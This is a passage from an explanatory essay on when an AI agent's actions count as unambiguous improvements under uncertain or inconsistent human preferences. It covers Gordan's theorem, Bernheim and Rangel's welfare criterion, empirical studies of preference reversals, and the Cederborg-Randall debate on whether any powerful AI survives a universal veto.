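| Uncertainty either way | Angle between outermost models | Width of the cone | Share of all directions | Chance that at least one of ten changes passes |
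|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 90° | 25% | 94% |
| 20° | 130° | 50° | 14% | 78% |
| 40° | 170° | 10° | 3% | 25% |
| 45° | 180° | 0° | 0% | 0% |

With 45 degrees of uncertainty, Ana might want the house warmer and noisier in equal measure, and Ben might want the reverse. No change is strictly better under both of those models. The only direction of change still permitted is warmer and quieter in equal measure, because Ana and Ben would be indifferent to it under those models and would gain under every other model in the range. With any more uncertainty, that direction is no longer permitted either.

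These figures are exact only for small changes. If extra warmth matters less as the house gets warmer, a large change can fail even though a small one in the same direction passes.

### Gordan's theorem

With more than two things to adjust, nobody can check the directions by drawing them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* includes an exact test that the mathematician Paul Gordan published in 1873. Write each model's favoured direction as a list of numbers g, one for each thing the agent can adjust, so that a change x produces a gain of g·x. If there are m models, exactly one of these statements is true:

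1. Some change x is strictly better under every model, so that g₁·x, g₂·x, …, gₘ·x are all above zero.
2. Some weights w₁, …, wₘ, none negative and not all zero, make the models cancel, so that w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ = 0.

The two statements can't both be true. If x is better under every model, the weighted sum of the gains is above zero, but if the models cancel, the same sum is exactly zero. The hard part of the proof is showing that one of the statements always holds.

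In the 45-degree case, Ana's outermost model is proportional to (1, −1) and Ben's to (−1, 1), so equal weights cancel them. In the 20-degree case, the outermost models are (0.94, −0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94). The two numbers in each of these models, and in every model between them, add up to more than zero, so no weights can cancel the models.

Models can cancel even when no two of them are directly opposed. Suppose the assistant has three models of Ana alone, with favoured directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of the models permit a cone of directions 60 degrees wide, but the three favoured directions sum to zero when weighted equally, so no direction passes under all three models. An assistant that compared its models only two at a time would miss this.

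The robust rule is slightly easier to satisfy than the first statement, because it requires a strict gain under only one model. Stiemke's test, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, says that a change that is no worse under any model and better under at least one exists unless the models cancel with *every* weight above zero. The direction at 45 degrees remains permitted because the outermost models cancel only if the models between them get no weight.

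If the models cancel, an agent that instead weighed gains against losses using the same weights could not raise its score with any small change. So a strict improvement is missing exactly when some choice of weights would justify the status quo, at least against small changes.

### Choices that conflict

More evidence can widen the cone when the agent simply knows too little, but it can't remove conflicts among a person's own choices.

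Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision by a menu of options and an ancillary condition, such as the time of choice or the default. They distinguish ancillary conditions from features of the options by considering what would change if a planner chose for the person. A car's colour is a feature of the option because a red car stays red whoever picks it. The time of choice is an ancillary condition because an option is no longer "chosen by Ana a day early" once the planner chooses it. If the time of choice were part of the option, the planner would face a set of options that Ana had never faced, and could not use her choices as a guide. Hunger is not an ancillary condition, because it affects how much she enjoys a meal no matter who orders it.

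Under the unambiguous choice relation, x beats y only if the person never chooses y from a menu that contains x, whatever else is on the menu.

This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Given a menu of all three, the person couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is, or a because c is. That contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that she chooses something from every menu. An agent that makes only unambiguous improvements will therefore never lead someone back to where she started.

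The unambiguous choice relation also ranks every pair of options that any criterion can rank without overruling a choice. A criterion overrules a choice when it ranks something else on the menu above what the person picked. Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and the unambiguous choice relation doesn't. Then the person must have picked y from some menu that contained x, so the rival criterion overrules that choice.

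Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation coincides with Pareto dominance among a person's several selves, one for each ancillary condition, under two assumptions. Every ancillary condition can occur with every menu, and under each one the person chooses as if she were maximising a utility function. Then x ranks above y exactly when every self strictly prefers x. If even one self likes y at least as much, the person is willing to choose y over x under that self's ancillary condition, so x does not rank above y. A weaker version of the relation, which tolerates ties, matches the form of dominance in the robust rule. Under the same two assumptions, the geometry of cones applies to a single person, with one half-space for each self.

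The match fails for people who overvalue the present, because their future selves can't choose what happens today. In the standard model, these people value all later benefits at only a fraction β of present ones, on top of any ordinary discounting. Bernheim and Rangel show that one plan beats another only if it is worth more even when its own benefits are multiplied by β for every period of delay and the other plan's later benefits are multiplied by β only once. Suppose β is 0.95, each period is a day, and ordinary discounting is negligible. A benefit 40 days away then counts for 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, in the plan the planner wants to recommend, and for 0.95 in the plan it would replace. The recommended plan's benefit would have to be more than seven times as large to make up the difference. A planner can therefore use the relation to settle some questions about putting off a chore, but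 very few about saving for retirement.

### Three options and a shelf of jam

One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples has no ancillary conditions. A person picks a from the pair {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a when all three are available.

The unambiguous choice relation has no cycle, even though her choices from pairs do. She never picks b when a is available, so a beats b, and she never picks c when b is available, so b beats c. She picks c from the menu of a and c but a from the full menu, so neither beats the other. On the full menu, a is therefore the only unbeaten option. On the menu of a and c, both are unbeaten, although she would pick c.

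Someone who had seen only her choices from pairs would conclude that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so every option on the full menu could be improved on. The proof that circles are impossible depends on knowing what she would choose from larger menus. An assistant that only asks people to compare two options lacks this information, and could lead someone through a series of apparent improvements back to where they started.

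A series of unambiguous improvements also isn't always an unambiguous improvement overall. Moving her from c to b is an improvement, and so is moving her from b to a, but moving her directly from c to a isn't. An assistant could therefore reach a in two permitted steps but not in one. This can't happen when the assistant checks actions against a fixed set of utility functions, because if every function ranks a above b and b above c, every function also ranks a above c.

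Another example draws loosely on an experiment by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam when offered it alongside any one other flavour, but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours. One could argue that taking nothing is best from the large display because the shopper chose it, or that strawberry is best because it wins all the simpler comparisons and thirty flavours are overwhelming. The criterion leaves both interpretations open, since strawberry and nothing are both unbeaten. An assistant doing the shopping therefore couldn't count either buying the jam or returning the jar as an improvement.

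Any reversal has this effect, however rare. A single choice of y when x was available stops x from counting as an improvement on y, and vice versa. If Ben picked the garden over the parking space 99 times and the parking space over the garden once, neither would be an improvement on the other. An assistant that needed an improvement before it acted would not convert either into the other. A planner could set aside the one choice of the parking space as a mistake, but would then have to justify calling it one.

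### How much real choices leave unranked

This criterion would be only slightly less useful if people occasionally reversed their preferences, but it would be useless if they reversed them about everything. The evidence suggests that how often they do so depends heavily on what they are choosing between.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which arbitrary numbers strongly influenced how much people said that familiar products and simple experiences were worth to them. In one, business students priced products such as wine, chocolates and books after considering whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest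 fifth at $27.91.

These numbers are effectively random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes in wine. If one person's valuation can vary this much, buying her the bottle is an unambiguous improvement only at a price below $8.64, and selling a bottle she already owns is an unambiguous improvement only at a price above $27.91. At any price in between, an assistant couldn't justify doing either.

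Ariely and colleagues found that once an anchor had set the general level, people's later valuations still followed obvious differences in quality and quantity. So an assistant could still conclude that the students would prefer a better bottle to a worse one at the same price. But it could no longer tell how they value wine against money. It also can't expect this problem to go away, because Ariely and colleagues found that the effect didn't decrease as people gained experience with a product, and that market forces didn't necessarily reduce it.

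Defaults have a similar effect on much larger decisions. American employers that offer 401(k) retirement accounts usually set a default share of salary for employees to contribute. Suppose an employee would keep a default of either 3% or 6%, even though they could switch to the other rate. Their choices then don't rank either rate above the other. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, use models with realistic parameters to study which default is best. They find that almost any rate could be best, depending on the theory of behaviour and the standard of welfare. The two defaults that hold up reasonably well are zero and the highest rate that the employer matches.

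Part of this ambiguity comes from missing evidence. Bernheim and colleagues list several reasons people might keep a default, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. Better evidence about which reason applies could narrow the range of defensible defaults, though employees' choices would still conflict.

The problem is much smaller for everyday choices. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) used two data sets to measure how many pairs of options the unambiguous choice relation can rank. One came from an experiment in which students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over several months. The students chose from every menu that could be formed from four two-instalment plans, and then from every menu that could be formed from four three-instalment plans. The other data set contained the grocery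 purchases of people living alone.

| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 102 students | 1,193 households |
| Choices | 22 per student | Ten years of purchases |
| Share of people with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked, among inconsistent people | 9.6 of 12 (80%) | 7,082 of 7,140 (99.2%) |
| Unbeaten options per menu, among inconsistent people | 1.32 | 1.31 |

None of the 54 inconsistent students had a complete ranking, but 52% were only one pair short, and 9% had half of a complete ranking or less. The average menu held about 2.5 plans, so the relation usually eliminated most of the alternatives to the best plan. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that the relation would give no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice, so its success with the real data reflects how people actually choose.

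These figures may be too favorable. Neither data set was collected by deliberately varying defaults, anchors or other ancillary conditions, and adding such conditions to the student experiment could only have removed rankings. Easy comparisons, such as between a month of heavy spending and a month of light spending, may also have raised the grocery figure. And because the households didn't face every possible menu, the relation contained cycles for 19% of them, as it did for the observer who saw only pairs.

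It also matters which pairs of options a person cannot rank. Bouacida and Martin imagine two consumers who both waver between B₁ and B₂. The first always prefers A to either, so the wavering makes no difference when A is available, but the second always prefers either to A, so two unbeaten options remain. For an agent that follows the robust rule, the pairs that matter are those that compare an action with the baseline. Suppose a random action is as likely to be better than the baseline as worse. Someone with complete preferences would then approve it 50% of the time, and someone who can rank only 80% of pairs would approve it 40% of the time. Two such people with unrelated tastes would both approve 16% of actions, compared with 25% if their preferences were complete.

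Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measured self-reported doubts rather than reversals, using a 2022 survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. Each person compared their own life with a life with perfect health and social relations but a lower income. The survey then raised or lowered that income according to the answer, halving the remaining range each time, for up to ten rounds. People could also answer "Don't know", which ended the exercise, and 26% did so.

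These people didn't seem careless. They took longer over the question that stopped them, and people in worse health, for whom perfect health was harder to imagine, were more likely to get stuck. Half of all respondents ended with a range of about €2 a month or less, but a few had ranges of more than €2,300, which exceeded the average income of about €1,800. The widest ranges overstate the doubt, because the survey recorded the range that remained before the person answered "Don't know". An assistant could therefore work out quite precisely how much income most people would give up for better health, but about a quarter would reach a point where they couldn't say.

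### Several people and too many optima

Bernheim and Rangel extend their framework to groups by defining a generalised Pareto optimum as an outcome that no feasible alternative beats for every person. At least one always exists, because if a person would choose an outcome from all the feasible ones, no feasible alternative beats it for that person.

In the wine example, inconsistent valuations narrow the range of prices at which a sale is an unambiguous improvement for both people. Suppose Ana owns the bottle and values it at anything from $8.64 to $27.91, depending on the anchor, while Ben always values it at $35. Any price between $27.91 and $35 is an unambiguous improvement for both. If Ana consistently valued the bottle at $18, any price between $18 and $35 would work. But if Ben valued it at $20, no price would be acceptable both to him and to Ana under her highest anchor. Leaving the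 bottle with Ana would then be a generalised Pareto optimum. Giving it to Ben would also be one, because selling it back would not be an unambiguous improvement for both at any price.

If the baseline is an optimum of this kind, no alternative is clearly better for everyone, so the robust rule permits the agent almost no actions. The more such optima there are, the more likely the agent is to start at one.

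Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, argues that there will usually be far too many Pareto optima, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose Ana would pay at most $5 for one more unit of some good and wouldn't part with a unit for less than $10, while Ben's figures are $8 and $12. Ben won't pay Ana's $10 and Ana won't pay Ben's $12, so they are at an optimum. If someone moved a few units from one to the other, their figures would probably change slightly, but they still wouldn't trade, so the new allocation and every other one nearby would also be optima.

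If Ana and Ben were consistent, each would have a single price at which they would buy or sell. Both could gain by trading whenever their prices differed, so an allocation would be optimal only if it made the prices equal. Because they are inconsistent, each has a range of prices, and an allocation is optimal if the ranges overlap, as $5–$10 and $8–$12 do. This is Gordan's test expressed in prices, because at any price in the overlap, some weighting of Ana's models cancels some weighting of Ben's.

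The difference grows with the number of people and goods. With I people and L goods, the efficient allocations normally form a set with I − 1 dimensions. Mandler shows that if price ranges like these affect every good, the set typically has all L(I − 1) dimensions of the space of allocations. For two people and two goods, this means the set is an area instead of a curve, and for ten people and twenty goods, it has 180 dimensions instead of 9.

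A planner who relies on this criterion may also have no reason to correct a small harm. Suppose that each unit Ben uses does 50 cents' worth of damage to Ana. If both consistently valued a unit at $9, Ana would gain $9.50 if Ben transferred one to her, so she could pay him $9.25 and both would be better off. With the inconsistent figures, Ana would pay at most $5.50 and Ben would still demand $12, so the damage would not justify any change.

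Mandler notes that planners who don't know what people want face the same difficulty. If a policy change had to avoid harming anyone under any preferences they might have, almost any existing policy would count as Pareto-optimal. This is a direct criticism of the robust rule and a general reason for the inaction that Carroll and colleagues warned about. The later published version (Mandler 2014) adds that even slight differences between a person's selves can make *every* allocation optimal.

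Bernheim and Rangel prove that competitive markets lead to a generalised Pareto optimum however strangely consumers behave, as long as firms maximise profits and every choice counts towards welfare. This result seems less impressive given how easy it is to qualify as such an optimum. They also prove that for any starting point there is an optimum that nobody unambiguously likes less than the starting point. But that requires only that nobody clearly objects, and Kurata and Nakamura's work showed why shared doubt is a poor reason to act.

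### Is silence the right answer?

Defenders of the unambiguous choice relation can reply that when someone's choices conflict, it is correct not to rank the options, because any ranking would have to come from something other than her choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) explains why looking for her true preferences instead may not work. Suppose a man splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he wouldn't feel guilty then. Asking whether he would like that doesn't help, because he would feel responsible for his answer too. He could choose the equal split every time, and a planner still wouldn't know which division would make him happier.

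Filling the gaps with a cautious rule also changes who counts as worst off. Burone and Decancq scored each person's life by the bottom of their range, then by the top. Using the bottom, 65% of the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know", and the average income of that tenth was €1,606 a month. Using the top, those figures fell to 20% and €1,075. A planner who treated doubt as a sign of low well-being would therefore direct help away from poorer people and towards undecided people.

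Another reply is that the number of dimensions is a poor measure of how much guidance is missing. If Ana's and Ben's price ranges were each only ten cents wide, the optima could still fill every dimension, but they would usually form a thin band around the old curve. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as people's inconsistencies shrink. The band isn't always thin, since Mandler shows that slight differences can make every allocation optimal. This could happen, for example, if Ana and Ben valued the goods at almost the same rate however they shared them. But then they could gain only a few cents a unit from trading, so little would be at stake.

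This reply works well for groceries, where people's choices leave few gaps, but badly for the wine, where the top of the range is more than three times the bottom, and for retirement saving, where a bad default could cost someone a lot of money.

In a later paper, *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2016) suggests weighing gains against losses instead. The paper considers people who can value the goods within a group, such as food or heating, but have no settled way to compare one group with another. A planner compares how much different people gain from each group of goods and maximises the sum. If one group of goods doesn't affect how much people value another, and each extra unit adds less value than the last, there is exactly one best allocation.

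For example, suppose there are 12 units of fuel, and Ana and Ben each get a benefit equal to the square root of the units they receive. If the planner counts their benefits equally, the best division is six units each, even if Ana can't decide how warmth compares with food. The planner has to compare Ana's benefit with Ben's, but doesn't have to settle the tradeoff between warmth and food for Ana.

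This is an advantage, but it applies to dividing fixed supplies of each good. When the household assistant has money for only one job, it has to choose between heating and a garden, which its principals may be unable to compare. Summing utilities would settle the choice only if somebody supplied the missing weights.

If Ana's choices between two options conflict, they don't show unambiguously whether a change would make her better or worse off. The robust rule keeps the baseline in every such case. This may be sensible for the same reasons as Bewley's inertia, but it doesn't follow from her choices.

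Often the assistant can let Ana decide. If she freely picks an option from a menu, no other option on that menu is unambiguously chosen over it, so letting her choose never violates the unambiguous choice relation. But if the assistant sets the default, decides how many options to show and picks when to ask, it controls the conditions that influence which option she chooses.

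## Whether any action passes when many people hold a veto

People have preferences about how others live and who holds power, as well as about their own heating and parking. Under the robust rule, an objection based on either kind of preference blocks an action. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI, argues that if everyone in the world held a veto, two people would be enough to rule out every such AI.

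Cederborg made this argument in online discussions, including one about *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay that criticises the idea of building an AI to do what a group wants. Cederborg was arguing against a proposal by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to restrict a powerful AI to Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

### Two people are enough

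In Cederborg's example, Bob believes that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics. He considers an AI that doesn't punish them unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world. Bob regards Dave as a heretic, and Dave strongly objects to being punished.

If a powerful AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be with no AI. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his own standard. So no powerful AI is a Pareto improvement on having none. Considering more actions doesn't help, because every action has the same problem. Offering Bob a larger share of the benefits doesn't help either, because he objects to the AI itself.

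Dave also goes unpunished in the world without AI. Bob prefers that world because it contains no powerful agent that is neglecting its duty.

Cederborg argues that Bob's strange-sounding morality combines common attitudes. Many people would condemn a witness who could safely report a serious crime but didn't bother. Many also believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and many care who is in charge even when it makes no difference to their own lives. Bob only has to hold these views more firmly than most people do. If one person in a billion were like him, a population of eight billion would contain about eight such people, and the chance of it containing none would be about 0.03%.

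A variant of the argument blocks far more than powerful AI. Suppose Gregg and Jeff are both committed to hurting heretics, but define heresy differently, so that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Then anything that improves anyone's life is worse for Gregg or for Jeff, and an agent that needed their agreement couldn't even relieve a stranger's agony. Gregg and Jeff have to be more extreme than Bob, since no benefit to themselves can change their minds, but again two such people are enough.

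Economists rarely face this problem. When they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement, they don't usually check whether it would disappoint people who want heretics to suffer. Cederborg points out that they can safely ignore such people because those people have no real veto over tax policy. An AI that faithfully checked everyone's preferences would give them a veto.

### Buying off a fanatic

In *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*, Martin Randall answered with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and an AI can make twenty more cakes and can also torture people. The heretics want cake and don't want to be tortured. The fanatic wants cake and wants the heretics to be tortured, and each cake a heretic gets hurts him as much as getting one himself helps him.

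Suppose the AI gives eleven cakes to the fanatic and one to each heretic. Each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Randall admits that this isn't especially fair, but everyone is better off and nobody is tortured. More generally, Randall expects Pareto improvements to exist whenever the possible gains from an agreement outweigh people's desire to harm each other, and notes that real fanatics and heretics already trade.

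How much the heretics can get depends on how much the fanatic minds. Suppose he loses *w* for each cake that a heretic gets. If each heretic gets *h* cakes, the fanatic gets the remaining 20 − 9*h* and loses 9*wh*. He is no worse off as long as

h ≤ 20 / (9(1 + w)).

| Fanatic's loss per heretic's cake (*w*) | Most cake each heretic can get | Cake the fanatic then gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 0 |
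| 1 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 19.8 |

If the agent is unsure of *w*, the robust rule makes it use the highest plausible value. Suppose it thinks *w* could be anything from 1 to 10. It can then give each heretic at most 0.20 cakes, even if *w* is really 1. In that case, the fanatic ends up about 16 ahead. He therefore benefits from the agent's uncertainty about how spiteful he is, and if he knows this, he has a reason to exaggerate his spite.

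The heretics can get something as long as *w* has an upper limit and the agent can cut the cakes finely enough. If the cakes must stay whole, even a single heretic can get one only if *w* is 19 or less. If no amount of cake can compensate the fanatic for a heretic's gain, the heretics get nothing. The fanatic could still have all twenty cakes, since Randall's heretics don't mind how much he gets. Bob would block even that, because he objects to the AI that hands out the cakes.

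Mutual spite can block every gift, even when the spite is limited. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each gain 1 from a cake they receive and lose 2 from a cake the other receives. If the agent gives Jeff one cake, it has to give Gregg two to compensate him, then Jeff four more, and so on. No supply of cake is large enough. In general, if Gregg loses *w* for each cake Jeff gets and Jeff loses *v* for each cake Gregg gets, no gift of cake to either or both of them can be a Pareto improvement when *wv* is 1 or more. Giving cake to other people doesn't help either if each of them is a heretic to Gregg or Jeff.

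Worse, under this rule an agent that counts every preference could be unable to help Gregg or Jeff but still allowed to destroy the cakes they already have. Each would lose 1 from the loss of his own cake and gain 2 from the loss of the other's, so both would be better off by their own standards, and the action would pass if nobody else minded.

### Would these preferences survive reflection?

Davidad's proposal was a variation on coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI built on this idea would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would do so only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. For example, someone who wants revenge on a family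 might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations, and someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might change their mind after seeing how much of this desire came from bitterness.

Randall put the chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements at 20%, but warned that this and the following estimates were neither stable nor precise:

- There was a 20% chance that Bob's views wouldn't survive this kind of reflection, for example because there are objective moral truths that he would discover.
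- There was a 50% chance that some improvements were compatible with his views. People might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs that each improved the world without determining its fate.
- There was an 80% chance that the idealised people negotiating over the AI's actions would find some ingenious solution.

If these three possibilities were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%. The overall figure of 20% is possible only if the first two always fail when the third does.

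Cederborg rejected all three. New facts can correct Bob's beliefs, but his view of the AI is a value, and it doesn't rest on reasoning that reflection could undo. Bob regards any powerful agent that commits this particular wrong as unethical, much as people regard a murderer as a murderer whatever he does afterwards. To Bob, an AI that created a successor unable to punish Dave would be refusing to punish him. Creating many human-level AIs would itself determine the world's fate. And if one person demands exactly what another refuses, a clever AI can only confirm that there is no solution. If the negotiators could get around this by bending the rules, so could the fanatics among them, and heretics would lose the protection the veto was meant to give them.

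Reflection would have to change everyone like Bob, not just Bob himself. If there were eight such people and each independently had a 20% chance of giving up the view, the chance that all of them would is less than one in 300,000. But a convincing moral discovery would probably affect them all similarly, so the true chance could be much closer to 20%. Cederborg's reply about ingenuity is stronger, because no amount of intelligence can satisfy contradictory demands.

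Randall eventually agreed that the argument was correct when the baseline is no superintelligence, after realising that Bob would object even to an AI that did nothing or made a single cake. Randall then turned to changing the baseline. The cake example still shows that Pareto improvements can exist among people who wish each other harm, provided they are willing to trade.

Many people may be willing to harm others even if they suffer too. Randall cites survey findings in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% agreed that they would take a punch to ensure that someone they disliked received two. Respondents didn't have to suffer the harm they agreed to, so these figures may overstate how people would behave. Someone who would accept one punch to inflict two is also making a trade, with a *w* of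 at least 0.5, which a supply of cake might easily outweigh.

One could also conclude from Bob and Dave that there is something wrong with giving everyone a veto. Arbital similarly rejects the claim that nobody can help a large group because its members want different things. It argues that an AI could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like, and that a definition of helping that excludes this is a bad one. This seems right as a criticism of a universal veto, but it leaves open which objections an agent may ignore.

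### Large groups without fanatics

A large enough group can block almost every action, even if each member rarely blocks one. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of passing under each person's models, independently of the others. In a group of 100, about 37% of actions pass, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In a group of 1,000, only about 0.004% pass, and an agent would have to consider about 16,000 unrelated actions to have an even chance of finding one that does. For half of all actions to pass in a group of 1,000, each person's chance would have to be 99.93%.

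Randall suggested that a powerful AI, with septillions of stars within reach, would have so many possible actions that many would be Pareto improvements unless people's demands were pathological. But the calculation shows that with 10,000 people who object independently, even a septillion actions chosen at random would almost certainly include none that passed. Instead of choosing at random, though, an agent can design actions to avoid the objections it expects, as Randall did by giving the fanatic extra cake.

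Independence is also unrealistic. People share many needs, so an action that harms one person is more likely than average to harm others. The agent may use similar models for people it knows little about, and so tend to predict that they will approve or reject the same actions. When objections cluster in these ways, a larger share of actions passes.

For example, suppose that 90% of actions are uncontroversial, and each person's models clear them 99.99% of the time. The other 10% are controversial, and each person's models clear them about 90% of the time. Each person's models still clear 99% of actions overall. But in a group of 1,000, about 81% of all actions pass instead of 0.004%, because nearly all the objections fall on actions that would have failed anyway. If everyone always objected to the same actions, 99% would pass, however large the group.

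Conflicts of interest have the opposite effect. Suppose a town of 100 people needs a rubbish dump and has 100 possible sites, one next to each person's home. A dump would harm only the person who lives next to it. Under each person's models, 99 of the sites are acceptable, but no site passes because each one harms someone. If each person in a group of 100 blocks 1% of actions, the share that passes can therefore be anything from 0% to 99%, depending on whether people object to the same actions or to different ones. Bob and Dave are an extreme case of conflict, because each objects to exactly the powerful AIs that the other might accept.

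### Improvements under every belief and attitude to risk

Even infinitely many models can agree if they have enough in common. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Make an Action Attractive*, consider a policymaker who wants people to choose one action, *a*, over a tempting alternative, *b*. Each action pays an amount of money that depends on the state of the world, and each pays more than the other in at least one state. The policymaker can replace *a* with a modified version, *â*, but doesn't know how likely people think each state is or how much they dislike risk.

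Pease and Whitmeyer ask when everyone who prefers *a* to *b* is certain to prefer *â* to *b* as well. If people always prefer more money to less and never seek risk, this is true exactly when *â* meets two conditions:

1. In every state where *a* pays more than *b*, *â* also pays more than *b*.
2. There is some λ between 0 and 1 for which *â* pays at least λa + (1 − λ)b in every state.

To see why these conditions are sufficient, consider someone who prefers *a* to *b*. She would also rather have a lottery that gives her *a* with probability λ and *b* otherwise than have *b* for certain. If she is risk-averse, she likes receiving the lottery's average payment in each state at least as much as the lottery itself, because it carries less risk. Paying her more than that average in some states can only make the offer better.

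Pease and Whitmeyer apply this result to a programme for smokers, in which *a* is trying to quit and *b* is not trying. Suppose that success is worth £100 to a smoker, failure costs £60, and not trying is worth nothing. The policymaker thinks that half of all attempts succeed, and wants the programme to pay for itself. The programme could charge smokers £12 if they succeed and pay them £12 if they fail, so that success is worth £88 and failure costs £48. This meets both conditions, because an 80% mixture of trying and not trying would give £80 and −£48. So every smoker who was willing to try before is still willing.

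The reverse policy, a £12 reward for success and a £12 penalty for relapse, makes success worth £112 and failure cost £72. A smoker who cares only about expected money and thinks she has a 38% chance would have gained £0.80 on average by trying, but now expects to lose about £2, so she doesn't try. Penalties can increase total attempts by attracting confident smokers. But Pease and Whitmeyer show that no penalty for relapse can guarantee that everyone who would have tried still will.

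Suppose the baseline is not trying to quit, and trying passes the robust rule under every belief and utility function in a smoker's plausible set. If none of the utility functions is risk-seeking, any modification that meets the two conditions also passes, so the policymaker doesn't need to check the models again.

A smoker who was certain to succeed would be £12 worse off than under the original programme. Pease and Whitmeyer call a policy Pareto-improving if nobody switches away from trying to quit, which is a weaker requirement than making everyone better off. If the original programme were the baseline, a modification would pass under every belief only if it paid at least as much in every state. The policymaker could do this by using outside money for the £12 payments and charging successful quitters nothing.

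The conditions are also stricter if some people may like risk. The second condition then requires *â* to pay either at least as much as *a* in every state or at least as much as *b* in every state. The £12 insurance scheme fails this test, because someone who likes risk may have wanted the chance of the full £100.

Adding a second person with opposed interests reduces the options further. In another of Pease and Whitmeyer's applications, a buyer and a seller have agreed terms for a risky asset, and any gain to one is a loss to the other. The only new terms on which both are certain to remain willing to trade, whatever their beliefs and degree of risk aversion, are a mixture of the old terms and no trade, which scales down the deal. Suppose the asset will be worth £100 or £20 and the buyer has agreed to pay £50. With an equal mixture, the buyer would pay £75 if the asset is worth £100 and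 £35 if it is worth £20. This is equivalent to buying half the asset for £25.

These results assume that the change doesn't affect how much people learn before choosing. If people can choose how much to learn and there are at least three possible states, they may choose *â* less often than *a* even if *â* is better for them in every state.

All these people prefer more money for themselves, so they agree about which outcomes are better and differ only over the odds and the risks. This is why a change can pass under such a wide range of models, as it could under Danan and colleagues' common-taste restriction. Bob and Dave, however, rank the outcomes in opposite ways, so no change in the odds or the payments can satisfy both.

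### Ways to make the veto workable

Side payments leave everyone's veto in place. They suit ordinary conflicts, such as the one over heating, where Ana could compensate Ben. But the agent has to know what Ben would accept, and under the robust rule the payment must be large enough to satisfy the most demanding model of his preferences. Payments also reward people for being difficult, and no payment can satisfy someone like Bob.

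Another option is to ignore meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about how other people live their own lives. Sen showed in 1970 that, even with two people, these can bring the ordinary Pareto principle into conflict with letting people make their own choices. In his example, a prude and a less inhibited man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would enjoy reading it, but would prefer that the prude had to read it. If each man decides for himself what to read, the other man reads the book and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the reverse, so the Pareto principle favours making the prude read it.

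Randall proposed a limited version of this idea, in which an agent would ignore objections to Dave's being happier but still count objections to his cracking his knuckles. This would stop Gregg and Jeff from blocking every kindness and stop the agent from destroying their cakes. Cederborg replied that it wouldn't remove Bob's objection, which concerns the AI's ethics, not Dave's happiness. Fanatics could also demand a specific treatment for heretics without mentioning suffering.

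Cederborg's most persuasive example involves no hostility. Egyptian builders used the stones of a ruined temple to build a newer one, which later collapsed too. Intef believes that anyone able to restore the older temple with those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither will accept an AI that fails in this duty. Each demand would be easy to meet alone, and neither is about how anyone else lives, but together they rule out every powerful AI because the same stones can't restore both temples.

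Ignoring meddlesome preferences can also mean disregarding people who are trying to protect others. According to Arbital, one advantage of coherent extrapolated volition is that a small minority who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, because most people wouldn't gain much from such cruelty. An agent that ignored all preferences about the lives of others would ignore that minority too.

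Cederborg would instead give each person a meaningful say over whether an AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Dave could then stop the AI from adopting Bob's wish to see him punished, and nobody would have to judge Bob's motives. Cederborg considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety, and admits there will be many borderline cases. Bob's objection may be one, since he could describe it as a preference about the AI. Giving people this say also wouldn't settle the dispute over the temple, because the stones aren't part of any particular person's life.

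An agent could also give a veto only to people whom an action affects, for instance by changing their health, home, income or freedom. This would exclude Bob, Intef and Ahmose, but still allow Dave to refuse punishment. Somebody would have to decide which effects count, though, and a believer may care more about a temple than about her income. The rule would also guarantee less, because the agent could leave Bob worse off by his own standard. That seems acceptable if the agent could otherwise help nobody, but the designers should say openly whose objections they have excluded.

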